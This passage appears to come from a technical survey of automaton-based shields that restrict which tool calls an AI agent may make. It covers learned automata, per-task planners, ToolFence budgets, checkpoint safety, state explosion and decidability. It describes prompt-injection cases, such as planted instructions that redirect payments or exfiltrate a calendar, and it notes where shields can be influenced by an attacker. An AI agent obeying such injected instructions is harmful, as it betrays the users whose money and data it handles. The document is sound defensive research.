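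Suppose the logs contain 400 identical runs of "verify, refund, email". The agent reaches the final state 400 times but never leaves it, so the rule deletes that state. The refund state then has no exit, so the rule deletes it too, and then the verify state for the same reason. Only the start state remains, and the shield blocks every call.

Each state the rule keeps must generally have an exit to another state it keeps. An agent could therefore keep making calls forever from any of these states, and the rule removes any part of a workflow that leads only to an end. But the paper also describes states without exits as the natural ends of runs, and the rule leaves none of these unless it has emptied the whole automaton.

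The program behind the results probably does something else, since 98 of the 100 legitimate tasks succeeded. Dang justifies pruning by saying that rarely visited states give unreliable bounds, which suggests counting visits instead of departures. Counting the end of a run as a departure would also work.

The reported average of 1.8 exits per state for the customer-service agent is also puzzling, because 620 transitions divided by 450 states is only 1.38. The average would be 1.8 if it covered only states with at least one exit, but then about 106 states would have none, and the pruning rule as printed would have deleted them. The higher figure doesn't make Praetor look better, because fewer exits would mean a stricter shield.

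The paper also counts three paths in this automaton that end in the tool read_db, yet it gives read_db as an example of a tool the automaton lacks. None of this refutes the measured attack rates, but another researcher couldn't reliably rebuild the automaton from the paper alone.

### An automaton written for one request

Logs can't be used to build an automaton for a task that nobody has done before. dystopiabreaker.xyz's *Mitigating prompt injection with model-defined finite automata over agent trajectories* (2026) proposes having a language model write a new automaton for each task. The model is given only the trusted request and writes the automaton before the agent reads any emails or web pages, so instructions hidden in that material can't influence the first version.

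In the post's example, the user wants to find the participants of a meeting on May 15th and create a follow-up meeting on May 19th. The planner writes this expression:

`(search_calendar_events | get_day_calendar_events)+ create_calendar_event`

The vertical bar means "or", and the plus sign means "one or more times". The agent must therefore look at the calendar at least once, in either of two ways, and may then create one event. A compiler turns the expression into an automaton, which needs three states:

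| Current state | Either lookup tool | create_calendar_event |
|---|---|---|
| start | run, go to looked up | block |
| looked up | run, stay in looked up | run, go to created |
| created | block | block |

The expression includes no other tools, so the shield blocks them in every state. If the description of the May 15th meeting contains an instruction to email the calendar to a stranger, the agent has no permitted way to send it. The expression restricts only which tools the agent can call and in what order, so an injected instruction could still change the guests or the text of the new event.

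The planner also has to foresee every step. If the agent needs a contacts tool to find someone's address, the shield will block the call. If the tool creates the event at the wrong time, the agent cannot look at the calendar again or correct the mistake.

When the shield rejects a call, the agent receives a reminder and can appeal to the planner, which may change the expression after reading the agent's transcript. That transcript can contain the text the planner avoided reading at the start, so an injected instruction could influence the rules. Progent's policy updates carry a similar risk.

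The planner's automaton describes what a request needs, which differs from what is usual and from what the shop permits. If a customer writes "refund order 17 right away", a planner that sees only this request might leave out the verification. A call should therefore run only if both the shop's own rules and the planner's automaton allow it.

Writing a new automaton for each task helps limit its size, since it only has to cover the orders in the current request. But each new automaton begins in its start state. If the assistant refunded order 17 yesterday, today's automaton won't block a second refund of that order unless the system has kept a record outside the automaton.

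### Rebuilding after a fork or a restore

Losing track of earlier actions can also be a problem within one task. Some platforms can save a checkpoint of a running agent, restore it later, fork a run into branches and merge them again. Suppose the platform saves a checkpoint after the assistant verifies order 17, and restores it after the assistant pays the refund. If this also restores the shield's state, the automaton returns to "verified" and allows a second refund, although the customer still has the money from the first.

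*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorises a payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L with R. A system that checked only the restored workspace might ask for the same approval again or pay both suppliers.

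Zheng and colleagues' system keeps a log of authorised actions that the agent can't edit and that a restore doesn't erase. It also links calls that refer to the same real-world action. When the restored branch reaches the approval step, the system uses these links to match the request to the earlier approval, which it reuses. Without them, it couldn't distinguish a repeated request for one approval from a request for a second one. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with the same calls, actions and authorisations can require opposite decisions if the links differ.

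Before a fork, restore or merge takes effect, the system computes a new automaton:

1. It lists every sequence of calls that could complete each outcome the task still has to keep available, and removes those that the policy forbids, given the actions already in the log.
2. It removes a sequence if following it could make another outcome impossible to complete while the calls so far are still compatible with that outcome.
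3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes.
4. If no sequences remain, it rejects the change and gives a proof. Otherwise, it builds the smallest automaton that allows exactly the remaining sequences.

Suppose the agent has the school's approval but has not yet paid anyone, and it forks the run to consider both suppliers, L and R. Two sequences remain, "pay L, ship from L" and "pay R, ship from R". The automaton has four states: nothing paid, L paid, R paid and finished. Once the agent pays L, the automaton allows only the shipment from L.

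The second step can reject plans that are each safe on their own. In another of their examples, a software team needs to keep two release procedures available. The normal one gets approval and then deploys, while the emergency one deploys first and files a report afterwards. The policy forbids deploying first and getting approval later. If the agent deploys immediately, it can no longer complete the normal procedure, so the system removes the emergency sequence. But then the emergency procedure can't be completed from the start, so the system removes the normal sequence too. No rules can keep both procedures available, so the system rejects the change.

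An agent can't avoid this by dropping one of the options, because only the authority that required an outcome, such as the school, may remove it. Otherwise an agent could make its plan look safe by leaving out something it still had to be able to do.

The switch to the new automaton also has to happen in a single step, so that a call arriving during the switch follows either the old rules or the new ones, not a mixture. If another call has gone through since the calculation began, the system discards the result and starts again.

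The log here serves a different purpose from Praetor's. It records what this run has already done, and a separate policy determines what is permitted next, so a past action doesn't become acceptable just because it happened. Zheng and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify the finite version of their algorithm and its main runtime guarantee. The guarantee requires the system to know the relevant calls and their possible orders in advance. The system rejects any call that doesn't match.

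Listing every possible order of calls can take a lot of computation. Ten calls that may run in any order have 3,628,800 possible sequences. The smallest automaton that accepts exactly these sequences has 1,024 states, one for each set of calls the agent may already have made, but each additional call of this kind doubles that number.

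## How the number of states explodes

Each extra call that may run in any sequence doubles the number of states, and each extra order in the refund shield triples it because an order has three possible statuses. Computer scientists call this multiplicative growth "state explosion". Extra rules, running totals, longer histories and even some short formulas can also cause it.

### Several rules in one automaton

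A product automaton combines several rules in a single diagram. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, a paper on temporal logic, define it for automata that read the same events. For two automata with state sets $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, the product has

$$Q = Q_1 \times Q_2, \qquad \delta((q_1, q_2), e) = (\delta_1(q_1, e),\ \delta_2(q_2, e))$$

Each state of the product is a pair of states, one from each automaton, and both automata process every event. In a shield, an event unrelated to a rule leaves that rule's state unchanged, and the product blocks a call if either automaton would block it.

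The automaton for order 17 has three states, and the one for a limit of three emails has four, so their product has 12. All 12 can occur, because the assistant may have sent any permitted number of emails at any stage of the refund. The numbers of states keep multiplying as rules are added. Ten separate three-state automata have 30 states in total, but their product has up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

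When rules concern the same calls, the combined automaton can have fewer states than the product of their sizes. "Verify before refunding" and "refund only once" each need two states, which makes four pairs. But the first rule blocks the assistant from refunding an unverified order, so it can never reach the pair in which it has done so, and the automaton for order 17 has three states. Ten rules about unrelated tools have no such overlap, so the agent can reach all 59,049 combinations.

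### Many orders

The same multiplication happens with a single pair of rules if they apply separately to many orders. Each order needs its own status, and the state of the whole shield is the list of all the statuses:

| Orders | Possible status lists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 243 |
| 10 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 |
| 30 | about 206 trillion |

Twenty orders is a modest workload for a shop's assistant, but no smaller automaton can enforce the same rules. The proof uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which two histories need different states if some continuation is permitted after one and forbidden after the other.

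Every status list can occur. To produce a given list, the assistant verifies each order that should end up verified or refunded, then refunds the ones that should end up refunded. This takes at most 40 calls, and the rules permit all of them.

Now take any two different lists. They must disagree about at least one order, which we can call order $i$. There are three possible disagreements, and each has a continuation that separates the two histories:

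| Status of order $i$ in the two lists | Continuation | Permitted after | Blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|
| unverified and verified | refund($i$) | verified | unverified |
| verified and refunded | refund($i$) | verified | refunded |
| unverified and refunded | verify($i$), refund($i$) | unverified | refunded |

The other 19 orders make no difference, since the continuation doesn't involve them and the rules treat each order separately. So no two lists can share a state, and a correct automaton for 20 orders needs at least $3^{20}$ states.

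The product of 20 three-state automata has 3^20 states, about 3.5 billion, and here that is already the smallest number possible. Minimisation software shrinks an automaton by merging equivalent states, and this one has none.

Changing the rules can help, though. Suppose the shop requires the assistant to verify an order immediately before refunding it, with no other call in between. The shield then has to record which orders the assistant has refunded, and whether the last call verified an order that is still eligible for a refund. That takes

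$$2^{20} + 20 \cdot 2^{19} = 11{,}534{,}336$$

states, about 300 times fewer. The first term counts the sets of refunded orders when no refund is currently possible, and the second counts the cases where one order is ready. The new rule is stricter than the old one, so a shield that enforces it also enforces the old one. But an assistant that verifies all 20 orders at the start would have to verify most of them again.

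### Running totals

A shield that stops several small payments from adding up to a large one has to record the total so far. With a cap of \$1,000 and payments in whole dollars, the total can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so the shield needs 1,001 states. Again, no two of them can be merged. If the total is $s$ in one history and a larger amount $t$ in another, a payment of $1{,}000 - s$ dollars is permitted after the first but not after the second. If the shop counts in cents, the shield needs 100,001 states.

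With a separate \$1,000 cap for each of ten recipients, the automaton needs $1{,}001^{10}$ states, or about $10^{30}$. A single \$1,000 cap on the total paid to all ten would still need only 1,001 states, because the shield would have to track only that total.

In the running example in *Trident*, a company lets its agent make payments of up to \$5,000 each to any of three approved vendors. A shield can check each payment against that limit without remembering earlier ones. If the company instead limited the total paid to each vendor to \$5,000, a plain automaton would need a state for every combination of the three totals. Counting in whole dollars, that is $5{,}001^3$ states, or about 125 billion. *Trident*'s policies can avoid this by saving values outside the states.

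The state counts from different sources of growth also multiply. A shield that tracks 20 orders and enforces a \$1,000 cap on their combined refunds could need up to 3.5 trillion states.

### Longer histories

Some shields record the most recent calls instead of the status of each order. Praetor, the shield that learns from logs, uses the current tool and the three before it. With 15 tools there are $15^4 = 50{,}625$ possible windows of four calls, and with 64 tools there are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$. The shorter histories at the start of a run add a few thousand more with 15 tools. If the window were five calls long, there would be 759,375 possible windows with 15 tools and about 1.07 billion with 64.

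Dang calls 50,625 a loose bound because consecutive windows overlap. The overlap limits which window can follow another, but it doesn't rule out any window. Praetor's customer-service automaton had only 450 states because the logs contained few of the possible sequences and Dang pruned the rare ones.

The number of states grows much more slowly when tools are added to a fixed-length window than when orders are added to the refund shield. Doubling the number of tools multiplies the number of four-call windows by 16. Doubling the number of orders from 20 to 40 squares the number of status lists, from 3.49 billion to about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$. However, the window keeps no record of old refunds.

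### More events without more states

An argument adds states only if the shield has to remember its value. Suppose every refund call must include one of 12 reason codes. The automaton for order 17 then reads 12 refund events instead of one. Its transition table grows from six entries to 39, but it still has three states.

Now suppose the assistant must also file a report that gives the same code as the refund. The "refunded" state must split into 12 states, one for each code, so the automaton has 14 states. Adding the 12 report events brings the table to 350 entries. The refund call takes the same arguments as before, but a later call now depends on one of them.

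Praetor attaches its limits on arguments to transitions, so refunds of \$5 and \$200 lead to the same state, and the number of states doesn't grow with the number of different amounts in the logs. But this also means Praetor can't compare an argument with one from an earlier call, so it can't enforce a running total.

### How short formulas become huge automata

Someone who writes a rule as a formula may have no idea how many states the automaton compiled from it will need. In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2015) describe a translation in which the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

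The first step produces a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA). An NFA may have several next states for the same state and event, and it accepts a trace if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Each state of this NFA is a set of requirements from the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. If the formula contains $n$ possible requirements, the NFA can have up to $2^n$ states.

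The second step turns the NFA into a DFA. After a given history, the NFA could be in any of several states, so the DFA uses the set of those states as its single current state. An NFA with $m$ states has $2^m$ sets of states.

*A Tableau Construction for Finite Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (2019) gives a bound of exactly $2^n$ on the NFA for a formula of size $n$. Applying the second step to that bound gives:

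| Formula size | NFA states, at most | DFA states, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$ |

In an earlier paper, *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi translate formulas into alternating automata, which can follow several paths at once and require all of them to succeed. These automata grow only in proportion to the size of the formula. The exponential growth comes from converting them into automata that must track all those paths in a single state.

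These figures are upper limits, but some formulas do require this kind of growth. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2023) constructs one about strings of $n$ binary digits. In each trace, a marker separates two lists of strings, and every string in the second list must also appear in the first.

This is close to the refund problem. Treat each string as an order number, the part before the marker as a round of verifications, and the part after it as a round of refunds. The assistant may then refund only orders it has verified. With $n$ binary digits there are $2^n$ order numbers, so there are $2^{2^n}$ possible sets of verified orders. The automaton needs a separate state for each set, because any two sets differ in at least one order, and refunding that order is permitted after one set and forbidden after the other.

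Five binary digits are enough to number 32 orders, so the automaton needs at least $2^{32}$ states, about 4.3 billion. Yet the length of the formula grows only in proportion to $n^2$, because it compares two order numbers digit by digit without listing the orders. The growth is doubly exponential because the number of states is exponential in the number of orders, as before, and the formula can now refer to exponentially many orders.

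Bansal and colleagues prove that using a nondeterministic automaton doesn't avoid this growth if every prefix of the trace must satisfy the formula. A shield has to meet this condition because it must keep the trace within the rules after every call.

#### Writing rules about the past

A rule-writer can avoid one of the two exponentials by using formulas that refer only to the past. "Verify before refunding" is easy to write this way:

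$$\mathit{refund} \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathit{verify}$$

For each proposed event, the shield checks that this formula would hold afterward. It only has to track which parts of the formula are currently true, and it can update this record one event at a time. A formula with ten parts therefore needs at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, whereas an ordinary formula of size ten can need as many as $10^{308}$. Aminof and colleagues give a general bound that is singly exponential in the formula's size.

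Past formulas can express the same properties of finite traces as ordinary ones, but converting one kind to the other can itself cause exponential growth. De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, conclude that rule-writers have to state a property directly in terms of the past to benefit from past formulas. Writing rules this way suits a shield well, because a shield decides on each call from what has already happened.

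#### Typical formulas

Most formulas need far fewer states than the worst case. The usual formula for "verify before refunding", $\neg\mathit{refund}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{verify}$, needs only two states in a shield. *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that the automata are often quite small in practice, despite the double-exponential worst case.

Minimisation is also more useful here than it was for the 20 orders. A translator works from the wording of the formula, so it may create many separate states for sets of requirements that are worded differently but equivalent. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) points out that minimising the intermediate automata can greatly speed up constructing a controller. The worst case is still doubly exponential, since some formulas, like the one about binary strings, have no small automaton.

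### What becomes infeasible

An automaton with billions of states isn't necessarily slow to run. Suppose the shop wrote out the automaton for 20 orders as a table, like the one for order 17. It would have 40 columns, because each order has its own verify and refund events. The shield's current state, by contrast, is just one of the table's rows:

| | 20 orders | 30 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the current state | 32 bits | 48 bits |
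| Entries in the full table | 139 billion | 12 quadrillion |
| Memory for the full table | 558 gigabytes | 74 petabytes |
| Time to fill it at a million entries per second | 39 hours | 391 years |

A large server could hold the table for 20 orders, although that is far too much memory to use for checking refunds. No shop could store the table for 30 orders, but the current state would still fit in six bytes.

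#### Running the shield

The shield can behave exactly like the automaton with 3.49 billion states without storing the full table. It stores a list of 20 statuses. When the assistant proposes refund(order 17), the shield looks up the status of order 17 and checks the call against the six-entry table for a single order. If the call is permitted, the shield updates that status and leaves the other 19 unchanged.

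Aminof and colleagues use the same approach for automata compiled from formulas. Their algorithm stores only the current state of the product, as a list of its components, and computes the next state from it and the event. This works even when the DFA would be far too large to build. For an NFA with 1,024 states, the algorithm uses one bit per state to record which ones are currently possible. This takes 128 bytes, even though the DFA may have $10^{308}$ states.

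The ten separate payment caps fit in 100 bits, ten for each total. The memory needed to store the current state grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so multiplying the number of states by 1,000 adds about ten bits. The lower bound for 20 orders applies to any correct shield, whether it uses an automaton, a database or ordinary code. The shield has to distinguish $3^{20}$ situations, which takes only 32 bits.

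#### Looking ahead

A shield that only checks the next call needs just the current state, but one that also avoids dead ends has to solve the game against the tools. De Giacomo and Vardi show how to do this in time proportional to the number of states in the DFA, which is efficient for a small automaton but a problem when the number of states is exponential.

The game about card refunds and gift cards had six positions for one order. Suppose the assistant plays it for 20 orders and waits for the result of each call before making the next one. At most one order is then waiting for a tool, and each of the others is in one of four positions: ready, declined, paid or closed. The whole game has

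$$4^{20} + 20 \cdot 2 \cdot 4^{19} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{13}$$

positions. The first term covers the moments when no call is in progress, and the second covers a pending card refund or gift card for one of the orders. A program that processed a million positions per second would take more than four months to go through all 12 trillion once.

#### Checking every case

The shop may also want to check the rules before using them, for example to see whether any permitted sequence of calls leaves a customer unable to get a refund, or whether a new version of the policy permits anything the old one forbade. Testing a few runs can find mistakes but can't rule them out. A program that checks by visiting every state has to visit all 3.49 billion.

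The program can save memory by generating states only as it needs them. For formulas about the past, Aminof and colleagues show that some of these questions can be answered with memory polynomial in the size of the formula, though the search may still take exponential time. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) presents a method that also builds an automaton piece by piece but is still doubly exponential in the worst case. Generating states on demand helps most when the search can end early, such as when the program is looking for a mistake and finds one.

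### Worst cases and the states that occur

A single run visits only a tiny part of a large automaton. An assistant that makes 40 calls passes through at most 41 states, including the start state. Even across many runs, most combinations may never occur. If no run ever involves more than three of the 20 orders, the number of possible status lists is

$$1 + 20 \cdot 2 + 190 \cdot 2^2 + 1{,}140 \cdot 2^3 = 9{,}921$$

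The terms count the ways to choose zero, one, two or three orders and mark each one as verified or refunded. An automaton with 9,921 states is easy to store and check.

Automata learned from logs are also small, such as those of Cho and colleagues, which have 7 to 43 states. But this doesn't mean that the refund rules need few states. For 20 orders and their 40 events, Cho and colleagues' method would produce an automaton with at most 41 states. That automaton would remember only the last call, so it could let the assistant refund an order twice.

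The 9,921-state automaton tracks every refund in runs that involve up to three orders. If a customer asks about a fourth, the automaton has no state for the result, so the shield has to block the call. This would limit each run to three orders, whether or not the shop intended such a limit.

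## Keeping data values out of the states

A shield for 20 orders can avoid a table with $3^{20}$ rows by storing one status per order and using the order number in each call to look up the right one. It can also keep account numbers, reason codes and running totals out of its states, but each needs a different kind of memory. Some of these kinds of memory make it harder to work out in advance what the rules will block.

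### Guards

A symbolic automaton puts a condition on a transition, called a guard, which the call's arguments must satisfy. For order 17, the transition from "verified" to "refunded" could have the guard

$$0 < \mathit{amount} \le 500$$

This one transition covers all 50,000 amounts from \$0.01 to \$500.00. Similarly, a guard that accepts any of the shop's 12 reason codes replaces the 12 separate refund events, so the transition table shrinks from 39 entries back to six.

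Overlapping guards can make an automaton nondeterministic. If refunds of at most \$100 lead to one state and refunds of at least \$100 lead to another, a refund of exactly \$100 has two next states. A solver such as Z3 can search for values that satisfy both guards, so the shop can find the overlap before it uses the shield.

Praetor's limits on logged arguments are also guards. But a guard only tests a value, and after the call the automaton's only record of that value is its next state. If the assistant must file a report with the same reason code as the refund, a symbolic automaton still needs 12 versions of the "refunded" state, one for each code.

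### Registers

Register automata, introduced by Kaminski and Francez in 1994, have a fixed number of memory cells called registers. A transition can copy an argument into a register, and a later guard can test whether a new argument equals the stored one. For the report rule, the refund transition stores the reason code, and the guard on the report compares the new code with it. The automaton then needs three states and one register instead of 14 states, and its size would stay the same with a million codes.

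Ray gives a similar automaton for controlling account access. When a user authenticates, the automaton sets a flag and stores the user's name. It allows an access request only if the flag is set and the requester's name matches the stored one, so Alice's login doesn't give access to Bob's account.

A fixed number of registers isn't enough to enforce "refund each order only once" if the number of orders is unlimited. Suppose an automaton has five registers and the assistant has refunded six orders. At least one of these orders, say order 17, is then in no register, and neither is a new order, 99. Since the automaton can only test whether values are equal, it can't distinguish the two. If the assistant verifies one of them and then requests a refund, the automaton must give the same answer whichever order it is, although it should allow the refund only for order 99.

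### One small automaton for each order

The number of memory cells therefore has to grow with the number of orders. Roşu and Chen (2011), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, give a general method for this, called parametric trace slicing. The rule-writer writes a rule $P$ as if there were only one order, and then puts a quantifier in front of it:

$$\Lambda o.\ P$$

This means that $P$ must hold separately for every order $o$. To check it, the monitor divides the trace into slices, one for each order. Let $\theta$ be a choice of values for the parameters, such as "$o$ is 17", and let $\theta'$ be the values that an event $e$ carries. The slice of a trace for $\theta$ is

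$$\epsilon{\downarrow_\theta} = \epsilon, \qquad (w \cdot e\langle\theta'\rangle){\downarrow_\theta} = \begin{cases} (w{\downarrow_\theta}) \cdot e & \text{if } \theta' \sqsubseteq \theta \\ w{\downarrow_\theta} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta' \sqsubseteq \theta$ means that every value in $\theta'$ also appears in $\theta$. In other words, the slice for order 17 keeps the events about order 17 and drops the order number from them. The whole trace obeys the rule if every slice does, as *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) puts it in its definition of acceptance.

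Here is a run in which the assistant works on two orders at once:

| Proposed call | Status looked up | Decision | Slice for order 17 afterwards | Slice for order 18 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify(17) | 17: unverified | run | verify | empty |
| verify(18) | 18: unverified | run | verify | verify |
| refund(17) | 17: verified | run | verify, refund | verify |
| refund(17) | 17: refunded | block | verify, refund | verify |
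| refund(18) | 18: verified | run | verify, refund | verify, refund |

The shield doesn't need to store the slices, because each order's status contains all the information about its slice that the rule depends on. For 20 orders, the shield needs only 20 stored statuses and the six-entry table for a single order. The shop also doesn't have to set the number of orders in advance. An order with no entry counts as "unverified", and the first permitted call about it adds an entry.

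#### Events that belong to several slices

Slicing is harder when events carry only some of the parameters. Roşu and Chen give an example using Java iterators, which are objects that step through a collection of items. A program must not change a collection and then continue with an iterator created before the change. In their trace, the program creates two iterators for one collection, changes the collection and then uses the first iterator again. The change event's only parameter is the collection, so the event belongs in both iterators' slices. Only the first slice violates the rule, because the program hasn't used the second iterator since the change.

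A shop would face the same problem if freezing a customer's account had to stop refunds on all of that customer's orders. The freeze event includes only the customer, Ana, and the refund event includes only the order, 17, so the shield also needs an earlier event that connects the two, such as open(Ana, 17). If Ana's account is already frozen when she opens the order, the new monitor for Ana and order 17 has to start in a state that reflects the freeze instead of the ordinary start state, because the freeze is part of its slice. An earlier version of JavaMOP, a monitoring tool that uses this approach, couldn't handle such cases because it required the first event in every slice to include all the parameters.

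The method works with any kind of monitor for the single-order rule, including ones more powerful than finite automata. Its main restriction is that the quantifier can only appear at the front of the rule. It can't express "some manager must have approved every order in the batch", which needs one quantifier for the manager and another inside it for the orders. Roşu and Chen accept this limit partly because systems that allow nested parameters tend to be slower.

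#### What the shield can forget

The memory needed grows with the number of orders the assistant has touched, but it is usually small enough to be practical. A million orders, with 64-bit order numbers and two-bit statuses, take about 8 megabytes plus some overhead for the index. Ray's version stores the entries in a sorted tree, which finds one among a million in about 20 comparisons.

A Java monitor can discard an iterator's entry once the program can no longer use that iterator. An order number never becomes unusable in this way, because a customer can mention an old order at any time. If the shield deletes a verified order's entry, the assistant only has to verify the order again, but deleting a refunded order's entry resets the order to "unverified", so the assistant can verify it and refund it a second time. The shop should delete a refunded order's entry only when something else prevents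 another refund, such as a payment provider that rejects refunds after 90 days.

### Counters

A spending cap requires addition as well as memory. Ray's automata can have a separate counter for each key, where a key can be an order, a recipient or a combination of values. For a daily cap of $c$ on payments to each recipient, the key consists of the recipient $k$ and the day $w$. The guard on a payment of $v$ is

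$$\mathit{spent}_{k,w} + v \le c$$

If the payment passes, the shield adds $v$ to the counter. It can track ten recipients with separate \$1,000 caps using ten numbers instead of about $10^{30}$ states. The shield doesn't have to reset the counters at midnight, because it uses new keys each day and their counters start at zero.

With fixed days, the assistant could pay a recipient \$1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another \$1,000 two minutes later. To prevent this, the shop could apply the cap to the previous 24 hours. The shield would then have to store the time of each payment and subtract each payment from the total after 24 hours.

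#### Budgets in ToolFence

Counting down also suits requests that permit an action a limited number of times. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) presents a shield that works this way. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, a language model converts the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the source of each sensitive argument and a number of uses. Ordinary code then checks each call against the list.

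In their example, the user wants to pay \$100 to BillPay. The permission fixes the recipient and amount and allows one use. If a planted instruction makes the agent propose \$100 to Mallory, the recipient doesn't match. If the agent proposes the BillPay payment a second time, all the arguments match but no uses are left.

ToolFence keeps two counters for each permission, one for free uses and one for uses it has reserved for a call whose result it doesn't know yet. Suppose the refund assistant has permission to refund order 17 once, and the payment provider stops responding:

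| What happens | Free uses | Held uses |
|---|---|---|
| The task begins | 1 | 0 |
| The shield reserves the use and sends the refund | 0 | 1 |
| The provider times out | 0 | 1 |
| The assistant tries again, and the shield blocks the call | 0 | 1 |
| The provider confirms that the first refund never ran | 1 | 0 |

The assistant can now try again. If the provider had confirmed the payment instead, both counters would be zero and the permission would be used up. This is better than a labeller that permanently records every timeout as a refund, because the shield can correct its record once the outcome is known. The shield also checks and reserves a use in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous calls can't both take the last use.

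Li and colleagues tested how much each check adds, using calls from the banking tasks in AgentDojo and the memory-poisoning attacks in Agent Security Bench (ASB). The table gives the share of unauthorised calls that still got through:

| Checks in use | AgentDojo banking | ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Adding the source of arguments | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| Adding the stage of the task | 45.2% | 39.8% |
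| Adding the budget | 6.0% | 0.0% |

None of these checks blocked a legitimate call. The budget check stopped 113 of the 285 unauthorised calls, but that number is large because Li and colleagues added calls that reused a spent permission to the ones the agent had proposed. The test therefore shows that the counter catches repeated calls, but not how often real agents or attackers make them. The five calls that still got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

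The whole system reduced the attack success rate against a Qwen3-max agent on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0%. On AgentLAB, whose attacks unfold over many steps, it reduced the rate from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to permissions that were too broad. When the agent needs a tool that the original list left out, a language model can grant a new permission, and an attacker can make a harmful step look necessary. A use counter can't prevent this, because the new permission comes with its own use limit.

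The budgets also last for only one task, so the shop still needs a lasting record of refunded orders to stop a customer from getting the same refund again tomorrow.

### When nobody can check the rules in advance

A shield with counters can still decide on each call quickly, since it only has to compare and update a few numbers. But a shop may also want to check in advance whether its rules can ever block anything, because rules that can't are probably a mistake. With a plain automaton, a program can check this by searching the states. Ray's Theorem 6 shows that with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can check it for every set of rules.

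The proof uses a very simple kind of computer, called a two-counter Minsky machine. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, of three kinds:

- Add one to a counter and go to a given line.
- If a counter is zero, go to one line. Otherwise, subtract one from it and go to another line.
- Halt.

A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, because one very large number can encode the contents of a whole memory. So no method can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it will halt.

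Ray turns any machine of this kind into a set of rules. The automaton has one state for each line of the program, along with the machine's two counters. Each "tick" event carries out the current instruction, so after $n$ ticks the automaton is where the machine would be after $n$ steps. The "halt" line becomes the forbidden state, so the rules can block something if and only if the machine halts. A program that could determine whether any given set of rules can block something would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

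Ray also adds a "safe" event that leads to a state where everything is permitted. The rules therefore always permit some trace, so the difficulty doesn't come from rules that are impossible to follow. Enforcing the rules is also easy, because on each tick the shield carries out one instruction and checks whether it has reached the forbidden state.

The result applies to counters with no upper limit. If a counter has a limit, a program can search all its values, as it can for the library's count when loans are limited to 20 books. A program can also search every case for a ToolFence permission with one use, because its two counters have only three possible combinations. Ray rules out a method that works for every set of rules, but a particular set may still be easy to check, even with unlimited counters.

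### Counters that only go up

Ray's Theorem 7 describes a large class of rules that a program can always check. Counters in this class may only increase, and each guard may compare a counter only with a fixed number. A rule about one key, such as an order, may use only that key's status and counters. No part of the rule set may read another part's memory.

Deciding whether these rules can ever block anything is in PSPACE, so a program can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, although it may take exponential time.

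#### Large totals become equivalent

Suppose the cap is \$1,000. Once the total exceeds the cap, its exact value no longer matters, because the counter can never come back down. The checker can therefore replace the total $n$ with

$$\sigma(n) = \min(n,\ 1001)$$

which has 1,002 possible values. It can treat payments in the same way, since a payment of \$1,001 and one of \$5,000 both exceed the cap from any starting total. With a counter that could go down, the checker couldn't do this. After subtracting \$500, a total of \$1,200 would be back under the cap and a total of \$5,000 would not.

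#### One order is enough

If a trace breaks the refund rules, some order must be the first to break them. The trace still breaks the rules without the events about other orders, because no order's status depends on another's. Conversely, any violation with a single order is also a violation in a shop with a million orders. The checker therefore needs to examine only one copy of the refund automaton.

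The last section's example of 20 orders with a \$1,000 cap on combined refunds could need up to 3.5 trillion states. Under Ray's conditions, the checker can search the order rule and the cap separately. The order rule has three states and a failing state, and the cap has 1,002 values, so there are 1,006 cases in total. Registers don't prevent this kind of search, since the checker only has to record which stored values are equal.

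#### Where everyday rules fall

| Rule | What the shield stores | In Ray's class? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify an order first and refund it only once | a status for each order | yes |
| Open an account only for the user who has logged in | a flag and one register | yes |
| Pay each recipient at most \$1,000 a day | a total for each recipient and day | yes |
| Send nothing after the user withdraws access | one flag | yes |
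| Refund an order only to the account that paid for it | a status for each pair of order and account | yes |
| Never refund a customer more than they have paid | two totals for each customer | no |
| Never accept more returns than loans, with no upper limit | the number of outstanding loans | no |

The rule about the paying account can be enforced this way because the key can be a pair of an order and an account. A payment for order 17 from account A changes the status of the pair (17, A) to "paid". If the agent then tries to refund the order to account B, the shield looks up (17, B), finds no payment, and blocks the refund.

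The rule about refunding no more than the customer has paid compares one counter with another. Ray rightly excludes such comparisons, even between totals that only go up. A counter that goes down can be represented as the difference between two counters that only go up, such as loans and returns, and testing it for zero means testing whether those two are equal. With enough of these pairs, a set of rules can again simulate a Minsky machine.

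It may still be possible to check a rule marked "no" in the table by itself. The undecidability proof needs two counters that go down, and the library's rule has only one. The shop can often rewrite such a rule, for example by setting a fixed limit on refunds to each customer.

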